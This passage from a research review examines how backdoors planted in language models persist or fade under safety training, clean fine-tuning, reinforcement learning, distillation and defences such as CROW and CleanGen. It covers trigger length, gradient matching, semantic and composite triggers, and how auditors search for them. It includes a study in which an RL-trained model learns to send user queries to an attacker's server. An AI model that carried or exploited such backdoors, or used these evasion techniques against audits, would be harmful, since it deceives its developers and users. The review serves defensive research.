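| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Long | 96.0% | 95.7% | 81.7% | 72.0% |

The short trigger faded first in all three models. At level 2, it worked at most 7% of the time, while the long one still worked at least 81% of the time. The heaviest realignment weakened the long trigger too, but it also damaged the models. On MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness scored from 1 to 10, the 13-billion-parameter model fell from 6.65 before any tampering to 4.98.

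Cao and colleagues explain the difference using activations from the middle layers of the 7-billion-parameter model. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction. At layer 20, a request with the short trigger had a similarity of 0.87 to the plain request and 0.56 to the trigger alone. With the long trigger, the similarities were 0.46 and 0.84. Refusals that the model learns on plain requests should therefore carry over more readily to requests with the short trigger.

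Results were similar in Vicuna, another 7-billion-parameter model, but the short trigger survived better than it had in the first model. After the heaviest realignment, it still worked 40.0% of the time, against 81.7% for the long one. The short trigger also moved Vicuna's activations further from those of the plain request, to a similarity of 0.73 at layer 20. We would expect this if overlap were responsible, but a comparison of two models can't establish that it is.

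Some of the long trigger's advantage came from its position. In further tests on the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the team averaged results over five styles of trigger after level 1 realignment. Triggers of 20 to 30 tokens placed at the end of the request worked 40.0% of the time, no better than the few random words in the table. Splitting triggers of that length between the start and the end raised the figure to 78.3%, while keeping them at the end but lengthening them to 60 to 70 tokens raised it to 76.0%. The team also used different amounts of harmless data when planting the short and long triggers, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of length.

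These results also call for caution because twenty refusals are very few compared with a developer's safety training. In a more recent test by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, a jailbreak with a longer trigger succeeded only 14.4% of the time after realignment, which suggests that the benefit of length can be much smaller. Long triggers are also less exact. When Cao and colleagues removed a random half of the words from the long passage, it still worked 63.3% of the time.

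*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the overlap explanation some further support from a different kind of experiment. Agents that already had a backdoor were trained to have a second one, with a known trigger and a harmless response. Across 115 experiments, this extra training erased about 56% of the original backdoors. No original backdoor persisted when both triggers were of the same type. Triggers of the same type probably rely on more of the same weights than triggers of different types do, though this result alone can't confirm that.

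### When clean training preserves the backdoor

Overlap with clean data can also protect a backdoor, if training on that data pushes the model in a direction that favors the backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* tested this on three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The backdoor made a model refuse to answer when asked whether a film review was positive or negative. The team first fine-tuned the models on clean examples of the same task, then on programming and mathematics problems.

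Ordinary triggers made of rare tokens did badly. After the first round of clean training, their persistence was 70% in the smallest model, 4.6% in a one-billion-parameter Llama model and 0% in the largest model. The trigger had 3 tokens in the smallest model, 15 in the Llama model and 10 in the largest, so a longer trigger did not guarantee survival. But the backdoors in the Llama model and the largest model had also started out weaker, with success rates of 87% and 46%, which may explain part of the loss.

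A fairer comparison is between two other triggers of equal length that both worked 100% of the time at first. The team chose one to make the payload easy to learn, and the other to make the backdoor gradient agree with the clean task's gradient. In the largest model, the easy-to-learn trigger worked only 4% of the time after the first round of clean training, while the gradient-matched trigger still worked 100% of the time. This is good evidence that triggers with the same length and initial success rate can differ greatly in durability.

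The team also directly compared how similar each trigger's gradient was to the clean task's. A rare-token trigger had a similarity of 0.20, and its success rate fell from 100% to 70%. The matched trigger had a similarity of 0.60 and stayed at 100%. The drop is puzzling at first because both similarities are positive, which by the one-step formula means clean training should have strengthened both backdoors.

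A bound in the study may help. It says that the backdoor loss after fine-tuning is at most

L(before) + (β/2)Δ² − υ Δ G c,

where Δ limits the total change in the weights, c is the gradient similarity, G limits the size of the gradients, and β and υ are positive constants. The middle term grows with the square of Δ, so over a long run it can outweigh the benefit of a weak positive similarity. But this is only an upper limit on the loss. The team also measured similarity at the model's final layer and not across all its weights. The two results support a general tendency without confirming the formula.

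These findings are compatible with those of Cao and colleagues, who measured how similar two inputs looked to the model when clean training taught the opposite response. The similarity here is between gradients, which already reflect what each kind of training teaches.

Ordinary precautions against forgetting can preserve this kind of backdoor. When the team fine-tuned the largest model on programming and mathematics without any film reviews, the matched trigger's success rate fell to 67%, and accuracy on clean reviews fell to 81%. Mixing in clean reviews kept accuracy at 88% and the trigger's success rate at 100%. The backdoor survived because it shared enough with the skill the clean reviews were meant to preserve. It is unclear whether this holds for much larger models, especially since Li and colleagues found in their own tests that attack effectiveness depended heavily on the model.

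### When reinforcement learning rewards the payload

In Zhan and colleagues' tests, reinforcement learning changed the backdoor very little, probably because the trigger never appeared during training. The outcome can be very different if the trigger is common in the training prompts and the payload helps the model score well.

Lai and colleagues studied a payload with that property. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller commercial model from Anthropic, on data that included some poisoned conversations. In those conversations, the assistant sent the user's question to an outside server that the attacker controlled and used the server's correct reply in its answer. The reinforcement learning that followed used clean questions and an honest scoring system.

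The training method, GRPO, samples several responses to each question. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one of four responses contacts the server and answers correctly, earning a reward of 1, while the other three answer incorrectly and earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the first response has an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. Training then makes contacting the server more likely.

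A behaviour can be almost absent at the start and still benefit. If 0.2% of responses contact the server and each training step samples 64 responses, the chance that at least one does so in a given step is

1 − 0.998⁶⁴ ≈ 12%.

Over 100 steps it becomes nearly certain. Once those responses earn more reward than the rest, the behaviour becomes more common and training has more chances to reinforce it.

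In the version without a trigger, the models contacted the server in at most 0.2% of responses before reinforcement learning, and in 40–98% of responses to training questions afterwards. The behaviour seems to need a minimum starting strength for reinforcement learning to amplify it. When Lai and colleagues repeated the procedure on a Qwen model with a more weakly planted behaviour, 600 steps did not amplify it.

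They then tied the behaviour to a trigger, a formatting instruction that often accompanies multiple-choice questions. On questions outside the training data, Qwen's rate with the trigger rose from about 1% to 30%, while its rate without the trigger stayed at zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 contacted the server in about 73% of cases with the trigger and 7% of cases without it. Training strengthened the backdoor and kept it mostly specific to its trigger.

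In one Qwen run without a trigger, accuracy on the training questions rose from 44% to 97% as the share of responses that contacted the server rose from 2% to 97%. Most of the gain probably came from the server rather than from improved ability, but a developer might take it for progress. The experiment favoured the attacker because the server had the answer to every question and the training environment let the model reach it.

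The models responded differently when the server's replies also contained advertising. Qwen learned to copy a recommendation for a brand of 3D printer, and its mentions of the brand on new questions rose from 7% to 68%. It no longer needed the server to produce them. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised the text as advertising and, because of its safety training, refused to repeat it, but that training did not stop it from contacting the server.

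The team also compared nine trigger phrases on Qwen, all common in post-training data. They tested the model before reinforcement learning, so the results show how precisely it learned each trigger, not how well each one lasted. Long, formal instructions worked best. With the best of them, the model contacted the server in 94–95% of triggered cases and 0–18% of untriggered ones. With short medical phrases as triggers, it contacted the server on 28–29% of prompts that didn't contain them, almost as often as a model whose poisoned data had no trigger (32%).

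Lai and colleagues conclude that length seemed to matter more than rarity. The medical phrases are rare in general web text but still leaked, and some of the long instructions contain quite common wording. They don't settle on a cause. A short phrase may give the model too little information to distinguish triggered prompts from others, which would produce the leakage we would expect from the one-layer example. But the phrases also differed in subject and format, so testing nine of them on one model can't isolate the effect of length.

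Leakage could get worse during reinforcement learning. If the payload earns reward on prompts without the trigger, training should amplify it there too, which would make the backdoor easier to notice. Lai and colleagues did not test this with the medical phrases.

### What a student model inherits

Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) studies a common form in which the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. Fine-tuning starts with the backdoored weights, so a backdoor remains unless training disturbs it. A distilled student starts from different weights and can acquire the backdoor only if the teacher's outputs show some sign of it.

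De Muri and colleagues first tested six backdoored Llama 2 teachers from earlier research, all of which complied with harmful requests when triggered. They distilled each teacher into a clean, safety-trained Llama 2 model, using an ordinary set of instructions in which the trigger words were absent or appeared about 1% of the time.

Very little of the teachers' backdoors transferred to the students. Attack success rates ranged from 10.3% to 93.3% in the teachers and from 0.7% to 5.7% in the students. Half of the students answered harmfully no more often with the trigger than without it. Five of the teachers had weak backdoors, with success rates of 37% or less, so there was little to transfer. The strongest teacher is better evidence. It complied with 93.3% of triggered requests, while its student complied with only 2.0%.

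The results changed when the trigger was three words that were each common in the distillation data but seldom appeared together. In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 teacher complied with 99.0% of triggered harmful requests, and its 3-billion-parameter student complied with 23.9%. When the payload was a switch to French, the trigger worked 92.1% of the time on the teacher and 62.8% on the student. Both students produced the payload only about 2% of the time without the trigger.

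The students learned the full trigger even though it rarely appeared in the distillation data. De Muri and colleagues argue that this happened because each word alone slightly raises the teacher's probability of producing the payload. Suppose one word raises the chance of a French answer from nearly zero to 1%. Someone reading the teacher's answers to prompts with that word would see French in only one in a hundred. The student trains on the probabilities themselves, so it receives that 1% signal every time the word appears.

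To test this, the team removed every example that contained any of the three words, then gradually put those examples back. For both payloads, the students' attack success rates rose with the share of these examples. Most of the effect came from examples with exactly one of the words, probably because there were so many of them. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with older backdoors, because the teacher stayed the same while the frequency of its trigger words changed.

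Frequency was not the only factor, since changing the student's learning rate alone moved the success rate of the French backdoor between 28% and 77%. In some other pairs of models, the transferred jailbreak also depended less on the trigger. For example, a Mistral student of a Llama 2 teacher complied with 20.7% of harmful requests with the trigger and 21.1% without it, so it had become less safe without learning a working backdoor.

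Whether rarity helps a backdoor survive therefore depends on the kind of training. During fine-tuning that opposes the payload, a rare trigger can limit how much the clean data disturb the backdoor, although many rare-token triggers still fade. In distillation, a rare trigger gives the student almost nothing from which to learn the backdoor. And if reinforcement learning would reward the payload, it can't strengthen the backdoor when the trigger never appears.

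## Do triggers based on meaning or style outlast fixed phrases?

Semantic triggers have outlasted fixed phrases in some tests, but those tests don't show that meaning was the reason. In the largest comparison, one semantic backdoor resisted a defence that mostly removed two others with the same topics. In another experiment, triggers with varied wording survived safety training no better than a fixed sentence, but they were much harder to remove for a defender who had already found some of them.

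### Two opposing predictions

Das and colleagues expected semantic triggers to be harder to remove than fixed phrases. A fixed phrase uses the same few tokens each time, so training may store the backdoor mainly in the weights that process those tokens, and a small repair could undo it. A topic such as beekeeping can be worded in many ways, so training may have to change more weights to make the model respond to all of them. If so, removing the backdoor should also do more damage to the model's other abilities.

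By the gradient-overlap argument, however, a trigger based on meaning should survive less well than a fixed phrase. Clean post-training data will probably never contain "velmorine", but it may well contain questions about bees. If a developer fine-tunes on 100,000 clean examples and one in a thousand is about beekeeping, the data includes 100 beekeeping questions with ordinary English answers, and each one trains the model directly against switching to French.

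This works only if the clean answers contradict the payload. For example, critical articles about a company might strengthen a backdoor that makes the model hostile to that company.

Both predictions could be right. Any one training step might weaken a semantic backdoor less than a fixed-phrase one, but more of the steps might weaken it. Researchers could test which effect is larger by taking a model with a matched topic trigger and giving it the clean fine-tuning that nearly erased rare-token triggers in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*.

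### Five ways to plant a bias

Das and colleagues compared the two kinds of trigger on Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The payload was a negative or positive bias about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. The team assumed that the attacker builds the model and then releases it, so the attacker can poison any share of the fine-tuning data. They tested shares of 5%, 33%, 50% and 100%.

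Two of the methods used fixed phrases made from 12 common words:

- **EmbedX** learns an internal representation that sets off the payload, then moves the representations of real words towards it.
- **CBA** needs several words in different parts of the prompt, so its trigger is also composite.

In the other three methods, the topic itself was the trigger:

- **VPI** fine-tunes the model on slanted answers written by GPT-4.
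- **SFT** uses slanted answers that come from the Llama model itself.
- **DPO** uses slanted answers as the preferred responses and the model's original answers as the rejected ones.

GPT-5-nano rated the negativity of each answer from 0 to 10, and the team divided the ratings by 10. The original Llama model averaged 0.13. These averages are not attack success rates, since an average of 0.37 could mean either that every answer was mildly negative or that a third scored 0.85 and the rest 0.13.

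No method produced much positive bias, probably because the model was already favourable. The best average for a topic was 0.10, only 0.03 below the baseline. The useful comparison is therefore between the negative backdoors.

### How CROW and CleanGen work

Das and colleagues applied two defences, neither of which requires the defender to know the trigger. Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, start from the observation that a model's internal state usually changes smoothly from one layer to the next, whereas a trigger can cause an abrupt jump. For each token, they measure the change at layer l as

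1 − cos(h(l), h(l − 1)),

where h(l) is the token's internal state after that layer. If two successive states point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.95, the change is 0.05. If the cosine drops to 0.60, it is 0.40. Averaging over all tokens and layers gives the consistency loss.

The defender has no triggered prompts, so CROW creates a substitute. It takes clean text and shifts the input embeddings slightly in the direction that increases the consistency loss. It then fine-tunes the model to minimise

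L(text) + α L(consistency, shifted input),

where L(text) is the usual next-token loss and α sets the weight of the consistency term. The model has to keep predicting clean text well while its internal states stay smooth despite the disturbance.

The reasoning is that a small disturbance can grow as it passes through the layers. If each of 32 layers enlarged it by 20%, it would end up about 340 times as large (1.2³²). At 2% per layer, it would not quite double. Training the layers to change their inputs less should stop a trigger's effect from building up.

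*CleanGen* (2024) filters the model's output without changing its weights. For each token the suspect model generates, CleanGen compares the probability that model assigned with the probability from a second, reference model. If the suspect model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.01, the token probably reflects the payload, so CleanGen replaces it with the reference model's token. The reference model can be weaker than the suspect model and can even contain a backdoor, as long as the two models don't share the same one.

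### What remained after each defence

The table averages results for the negative backdoors across the three topics and four shares of poisoned data. It covers only runs in which the model learned slanted answers alone. In other runs, the team put a normal answer before the slanted one, which had no consistent effect across methods. The original model scored 0.46 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

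| Method | Trigger | Negativity before defence | After CROW | After CleanGen | MMLU before defence | After CROW | After CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | Fixed | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| EmbedX | Fixed | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| VPI | Semantic | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| SFT | Semantic | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
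| DPO | Semantic | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

The last two MMLU figures after CleanGen are averages of the individual scores that Das and colleagues list. Their summary row gives 0.24 for both methods, which can't be right because none of the individual scores is below 0.44.

Das and colleagues conclude that semantic triggers are generally better at producing negative bias. The averages support that, but much of the gap comes from VPI, and SFT scored about the same as the two fixed-phrase methods.

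Subtracting the baseline of 0.13 from each score gives an estimate of how much bias survived CROW. VPI kept all of its added negativity, EmbedX about two-thirds, CBA a quarter, DPO about a fifth and SFT none. These shares are approximate because the scores are rounded and some of the starting effects are small. Even so, VPI and SFT, which are both semantic methods, came first and last, and EmbedX, which uses a fixed phrase, came second. We would not expect this order if trigger type decided the outcome.

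CleanGen brought every method back to within 0.01 of the baseline, but it had an ideal reference, the original untampered Llama model. A defender who has that model could use it instead, unless the later fine-tuning added something worth keeping. CleanGen also requires running two models at once. It doesn't remove the backdoor from the weights, so the backdoor is still there if someone later turns the filter off, and CleanGen's success is weak evidence about persistence.

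CROW reduced general ability in every case. The model with the SFT backdoor lost 0.11 on MMLU, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for the two fixed-phrase methods. The DPO model scored 0.29 after CROW, barely above the 0.25 expected from random guessing, but it had already lost much of its ability when the team planted the backdoor. These results fit the prediction that removing semantic backdoors does more damage to general ability. However, the VPI model lost 0.06 and still kept its backdoor, so CROW itself must cause some of the damage.

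### Same topics, opposite outcomes

The runs with entirely poisoned data allow a closer comparison of VPI and SFT because both backdoors started out strong. SFT averaged 0.42 and VPI 0.39. After CROW, SFT fell to 0.11 but VPI rose to 0.46, even though the model, topics, defence and share of poisoned data were the same.

The most obvious difference is the source of the slanted answers. Das and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's answers made better training data than Llama's own. That may be true, but VPI also used its original code and settings, so we can't tell which of these changes was responsible, only that the trigger wasn't.

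The same runs also show that SFT's average is misleading, because nearly all of its apparent effect came from the runs with no clean data. At poisoned shares of 50% or less, SFT averaged 0.14, so it had hardly planted a backdoor. Without clean examples, nothing in the fine-tuning taught the model to stay neutral about other subjects, and none of the study's four measures covers whether the negativity spread to them.

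Even VPI's resistance depended on the topic. When the training answers began with a normal response, CROW cut average negativity about abortion from 0.49 to 0.21, but negativity rose from 0.49 to 0.58 for Joe Biden and from 0.50 to 0.54 for OpenAI. VPI may have survived because CROW is designed to detect abrupt internal changes, and a topic the model already understood might not cause any, but this doesn't explain why CROW worked on abortion or why it removed the SFT backdoors on all three topics.

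The fixed-phrase side of the comparison has problems too. The triggers were common words, so the results may not apply to rare strings. The prompts containing them were also about the three topics, so the model could have learned to react partly to the topic. And because CBA requires several words to appear together, its results mix the effect of fixed wording with the effect of requiring a combination.

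The team also tested CBA and SFT on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, where the averages were again close, at 0.22 and 0.21. With entirely poisoned data, SFT was stronger on all three topics, though only slightly on abortion (0.31 against 0.29). The results on the larger model therefore follow the same pattern, but they don't separate the effect of trigger type from that of training method.

### CROW is not ordinary fine-tuning

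A backdoor may survive CROW but not ordinary post-training, or the reverse. Min and colleagues compared CROW with plain fine-tuning, using 100 clean examples for each. For five backdoors that made the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model refuse requests, plain fine-tuning reduced the average ASR from 90% to 63%, while CROW reduced it to 7%.

Which backdoor survived better also depended on the kind of training. An attack with multiple triggers still worked 91.5% of the time after plain fine-tuning but only 7.5% of the time after CROW. A composite trigger worked 84.2% of the time after plain fine-tuning and 25.0% after CROW. A third attack's success rate fell to 1.1% after plain fine-tuning alone.

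Min and colleagues also found that CROW reduced the ASR of a sentiment-biasing version of VPI from 81.7% to 0.8% on the same model. Das and colleagues' VPI backdoors mostly survived. This may be partly because Das and colleagues poisoned at least 5% of their data, while Min and colleagues poisoned less than 1%. But the two teams also scored bias differently and used different training data, so these results don't show how much the poisoning rate mattered.

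### Varied wording under safety training

Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) come closer to testing ordinary safety training in *AdvBDGen*. They poisoned up to 5% of the preference data for Mistral 7B so that it gave harmful answers when triggered. One trigger was a fixed, neutral sentence at the start of the prompt. Another was a subtle pattern in how a trained model had paraphrased the prompt, so the wording differed from prompt to prompt.

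The team calls the paraphrases semantic triggers. By this report's definitions they are closer to stylistic triggers, because they change a prompt's wording but not its meaning. This matters when comparing the experiment with Das and colleagues' topic triggers, because a clean dataset may contain many examples about OpenAI but is less likely to contain one model's particular way of rephrasing prompts.

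Paraphrase triggers worked about as often as the fixed sentence, and Pathmanathan and colleagues report that both were equally resistant to later safety training. Sanderson and colleagues, however, found that clean preference training almost completely suppressed fixed-phrase jailbreaks. The two teams planted their backdoors at different stages and trained them differently, which may explain the different results.

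When the defender knew some of the triggers, the paraphrase backdoor resisted retraining far better than the fixed-sentence backdoor. The team attached the known triggers to clean prompts and retrained the model to prefer safe answers. The paraphrase backdoor held up better even when the defender had 1,000 examples of the trigger, as many as the attacker had used. A defender who finds the fixed sentence has the whole trigger, while each paraphrase found covers only some of the possible wordings.

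In a later version, Pathmanathan and colleagues tried latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well even while its internal activations are disturbed. This substantially weakened both kinds of backdoor. Varied wording seems to help a backdoor survive defences that rely on examples of the trigger, but it seems to matter much less against defences that work on the model's internal states. VPI's resistance to CROW shows that this pattern isn't reliable.

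### Paraphrases and accidental activation

A trigger that works in many wordings is also easier to set off by accident. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, tested how far a backdoor extends beyond the words used in training. Emergent misalignment is a side effect in which training on one narrow kind of harmful answer makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Saxena fine-tuned three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on bad medical advice, with no good examples for contrast. Every training example included an instruction to put the response between two tags.

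On eight unrelated, open-ended questions, the models gave misaligned answers 12.2–22.8% of the time with the instruction and 0.0–1.0% without it. The models had linked the bad behaviour to the instruction even though fine-tuning never showed them how to behave without it. A standard safety test would therefore probably have missed this behaviour.

Saxena then reworded the instruction for the 14-billion-parameter model. The original wording produced misaligned answers 21.8% of the time, a close paraphrase 11.2% and a vaguer one 10.0%. Another experiment used a training instruction to begin with a phrase about something looking like a duck. The rate was 17.5% with that wording and between 15.0% and 23.8% with three other duck phrases.

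Saxena concludes that the models respond to meaning and not to exact wording, unlike classical backdoors, which a small change would disable. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because both paraphrases of the formatting instruction still named the same two tags, and every duck phrase still contained the word "duck". A model that reacted to those words alone could have produced similar results. A small change doesn't always disable a fixed phrase, as Souly and colleagues found with lookalikes and Bullwinkel and colleagues found with fragments. A better test would keep the meaning and replace all the distinctive words, then keep those words and change the meaning.

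For accidental activation, it hardly matters whether the model recognises a meaning or a shared word. What matters is how often users write something close enough. Let qᵢ be the share of prompts that contain wording i, and aᵢ the chance that this wording produces the payload. If each prompt contains at most one of the wordings, the payload appears in a share of prompts equal to

q₁a₁ + q₂a₂ + … + qₙaₙ.

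Suppose one prompt in a million contains the exact trigger and one in 10,000 contains a paraphrase. If the exact trigger works 21.8% of the time and paraphrases work 10% of the time, a million prompts would produce the payload about 0.2 times through the exact trigger and 10 times through paraphrases. Paraphrases would account for about 98% of the activations despite their lower success rate.

An attacker could try to reduce accidental activations by requiring a second cue. Saxena's results also suggest that leakage depends on the payload. Without the trigger, models trained on harmful financial advice gave misaligned answers 6.3–16.3% of the time, compared with 1.3–2.5% for models trained on harmful advice about extreme sports. Saxena attributes this to ideas such as risk and investment being common in general knowledge, which makes the bad behaviour harder to confine.

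None of these models received further clean training, so the study measures how precisely a model learns a trigger, not how long the backdoor lasts. It also doesn't test whether clean training would make the paraphrases stop working before the original wording does, as happened with lookalikes of Souly and colleagues' fixed trigger.

### Style and code

There is little evidence on purely stylistic triggers, partly because the backdoors can be hard to plant. Pathmanathan and colleagues used an informal style as a trigger, with a language model rewriting the prompts in that style. It did not reliably produce a working backdoor at poisoning rates of up to 5%. The fixed sentence reached an attack success rate of 50% with 1% of the data poisoned and 63% with 5%.

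Many people already write to chatbots informally, so the model may have learned from clean examples to answer informal prompts normally. This would fit the prediction that a common trigger works less well because it overlaps with clean data, but the team tested only one style and did not measure overlap. A rarer style might work better. The style also became a usable trigger once the team trained the paraphrasing model to produce a pattern that another model could learn.

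Earlier style and sentence-structure attacks succeeded on text classifiers, which are easier targets because they only have to choose a label. When Pathmanathan and colleagues used the same fixed trigger for both tasks, poisoning 5% of the data gave an ASR of 94% on classification and 63% on text generation. Success on a classifier is therefore weak evidence that a style trigger would work in a chatbot, and even weaker evidence that the backdoor would survive post-training.

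Researchers can also compare triggers in code, where they can add a plain-language comment or change the structure, for example by renaming a variable, without affecting what the program does. Structural changes resemble the ordinary differences between programmers, so a model might learn to react to unusual-looking code in general rather than to one particular change. If so, we would expect more accidental activations than with a distinctive comment. Finding out whether the backdoor would also fade faster would require a test with matched payloads and clean training.

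Min and colleagues' experiments with code don't provide that test because they used only one attack, in which a hidden fixed trigger made the model insert a harmless print command. Fine-tuning on 100 clean examples cut the attack's ASR from 63% to 3% in a 7-billion-parameter code model and from 73% to 10% in a 13-billion-parameter one. The examples came from a general instruction dataset, not a coding one, so clean data may not always need to match the backdoor's setting closely to weaken it.

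## What does requiring several cues at once change?

Requiring several cues makes a backdoor much harder to set off by accident, and therefore harder for random testing to find. No study appears to have isolated the effect of requiring several cues on whether the backdoor survives safety fine-tuning.

A composite trigger, such as a question about beekeeping that is also a formal letter, is a logical "and". A model can also contain several independent triggers, any one of which is enough, which is a logical "or". If two unrelated cues occur in shares p₁ and p₂ of all prompts, the share that sets off the backdoor is

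p₁p₂ if it needs both cues, and

p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂ if either one will do.

If two cues each occur independently in one prompt in 1,000, a trigger that needs both fires on one prompt in a million, and a trigger that needs either one fires on about one in 500. Researchers call both designs "multi-trigger". Chen and colleagues use the term for attacks that need every cue, while Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, use it for triggers that each work alone.

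### The Composite Backdoor Attack

Earlier attacks on text classifiers had combined several common words in one sentence. In October 2023, Huang, Zhao and colleagues spread the words across different parts of the prompt in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*. Their trigger was one ordinary word in the instruction, which describes the task, and one in the input, which is the text to work on.

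The experiments covered five text models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. The payload was a fixed label on two classification tasks and, on general instructions, a malicious link at the end of the answer. With 10% of the data poisoned, the attack success rate was close to 100% in every case, and incomplete triggers almost never activated the backdoor.

The main result comes from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that sorted messages by emotion. With 3% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded every time, while incomplete or misplaced cues produced the target label at most 2.06% of the time. An unpoisoned model wrongly gave that label to 2.2–3.0% of the same kinds of prompt, so false activations were no more common than ordinary mistakes.

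This precision depended on contrast examples, which are training prompts with incomplete or misplaced cues and normal answers. The table shows how often the same model gave the target label with 10% of the data poisoned:

| Contrast examples in training | Both words in place | Instruction word only | Input word only | Both words in the instruction | Both words in the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
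| None | 100% | 1.9% | 100% | 95.2% | 100% |
| Missing words | 100% | 2.4% | 2.6% | 44.3% | 22.6% |
| Missing and misplaced words | 99.9% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% | 1.7% |

Without contrast examples, the model learned a one-word trigger and ignored the other cue. Testers would not see this from the attack success rate alone, so they have to measure each cue of a composite backdoor separately. The cues can also differ in strength. When Huang and colleagues paired a word with a patch on an image, the word alone in some cases triggered the backdoor more than 60% of the time, while the patch alone almost never did.

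The extra precision required more tampering, because the contrast examples came on top of the 3% and brought the total to several times that share of the data. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the composite trigger worked 61% of the time on average across the five models, while its two words worked 83% and 93% of the time as single triggers. Larger models also needed more poison, although the pattern was erratic. A 30-billion-parameter model reached 97% with 3% of the data poisoned but only 50% with 5%. The team suspects that models in such cases learn the contrast examples too well and start to associate the cues with not producing the payload.

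Composite triggers aren't always harder to plant. In *BackdoorLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested different triggers on four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, using the same training settings for each trigger. For a payload that slanted the sentiment of answers, a composite trigger worked 81% of the time on average, and a single word worked 79% of the time.

The Composite Backdoor Attack largely evaded a filter that looks for out-of-place words in prompts. The filter caught none of the trigger words in the instruction and 12% of those in the input. Putting one trigger word in each part of the prompt made each part look less unusual than a part containing both, but the prompt as a whole looked about equally unusual either way. These results cover the detection of triggered prompts in use and don't show how hard it would be for an auditor to find an unknown trigger.

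### How long a random search takes

Suppose a tester sends a model 100,000 independent prompts, and each of two unrelated cues occurs in one prompt in 1,000. The chance of including a particular cue at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^100,000 ≈ 100%,

while the chance of including both cues in the same prompt is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%.

On average, the test contains 100 prompts with the first cue, 100 with the second, and 0.1 with both. Requiring a third, equally rare cue would lower the chance of finding the backdoor to about 0.01%. These figures assume that the payload always appears when triggered and that the tester notices it.

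After release, however, a service that handles a billion similar prompts a day would receive the two-cue trigger about 1,000 times a day by chance. Developers who monitor real use could therefore come across a conspicuous payload that their tests had missed.

### What gives a pair of cues away

The one-in-a-million figure assumes that the cues are unrelated. If the first cue appears in one prompt in 1,000, and one in 20 of those prompts also has the second, the pair occurs in one prompt in 20,000. A test of 100,000 prompts then has a 99.3% chance of including the pair at least once. Beekeeping and formal letters may be nearly independent, but a prompt about beekeeping is more likely than most to mention honey. Topics that form a natural conversation are also likely to occur together more often than chance would predict, which makes the trigger easier to find. Hao, Yang and Lin (2024), in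 *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models*, spread two topics over different turns of a conversation, and one of their pairs combined a harmless topic with a closely related crime.

Partial matches can matter even more because they are much more common than full ones. If two unrelated cues each appear in one in 1,000 prompts, about 2,000 prompts in a million contain exactly one of them. If a single cue produces the payload 1% of the time, those prompts produce about 20 activations, compared with one from the full pair. The chance of seeing the payload at least once in 100,000 prompts then rises from 9.5% to about 88%.

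Real backdoors vary widely in how often part of a trigger activates them. *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers* (2024) spread triggers over several turns, and the full triggers worked up to 99.65% of the time. In a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, half of a trigger worked less than 10% of the time, and close to 0% for the most carefully chosen triggers. Random testing would quickly find the payload at a 10% rate, but at a rate near zero, the backdoor would keep most of the protection it gets from requiring several cues.

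A competent auditor would also search for individual cues. Suppose the trigger combines one of 1,000 possible topics with one of 1,000 possible styles. Testing every pair takes a million trials. If the right topic alone causes some measurable change, the auditor can find it in at most 1,000 trials, then hold it fixed and try the 1,000 styles, for a total of at most 2,000 trials. The change could be a small rise in the payload's probability or an unusual internal state, rather than the payload itself.

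An auditor can also start from the weights. Khilar's scan identifies one token from a trigger phrase, and the auditor can then try likely completions. The triggers tested were single phrases, not separately required cues, so it's unclear how well the scan would work on a composite trigger. The scan can also fail against an attacker who anticipates it. When Khilar penalised the change it detects in the weights during training, the scan missed both backdoors it had previously found, and both still worked every time.

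### Several independent triggers in one model

If a model has three triggers that work independently, each present in one prompt in 1,000, then 1,000 random prompts have a 95% chance of including at least one, compared with 63% for a model with a single trigger. The chance that they include all three is only about 25%. A tester is therefore more likely to discover that something is wrong, but also quite likely to stop before finding every trigger.

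In July 2025, Sivapiromrat and colleagues reported testing whether such triggers interfere with each other. They used three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and each trigger was a two-word name that made the model misclassify text. They planted three unrelated names, first in separate models and then together in one. Each name's success rate changed by less than two percentage points, and all stayed between 88% and 99%. When the text contained a name that was not a trigger, the models gave the same wrong answer about 20% of the time.

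*BackdoorLLM* shows that several triggers don't always coexist in one model. On the sentiment payload, its attack that any one of several triggers could activate succeeded only 19% of the time on average, far less often than the single-word and composite triggers. The number of poisoned examples per trigger may explain why this result differs from that of Sivapiromrat and colleagues, who gave every trigger its own full set. With a jailbreak payload, all three designs in the benchmark worked more than 80% of the time.

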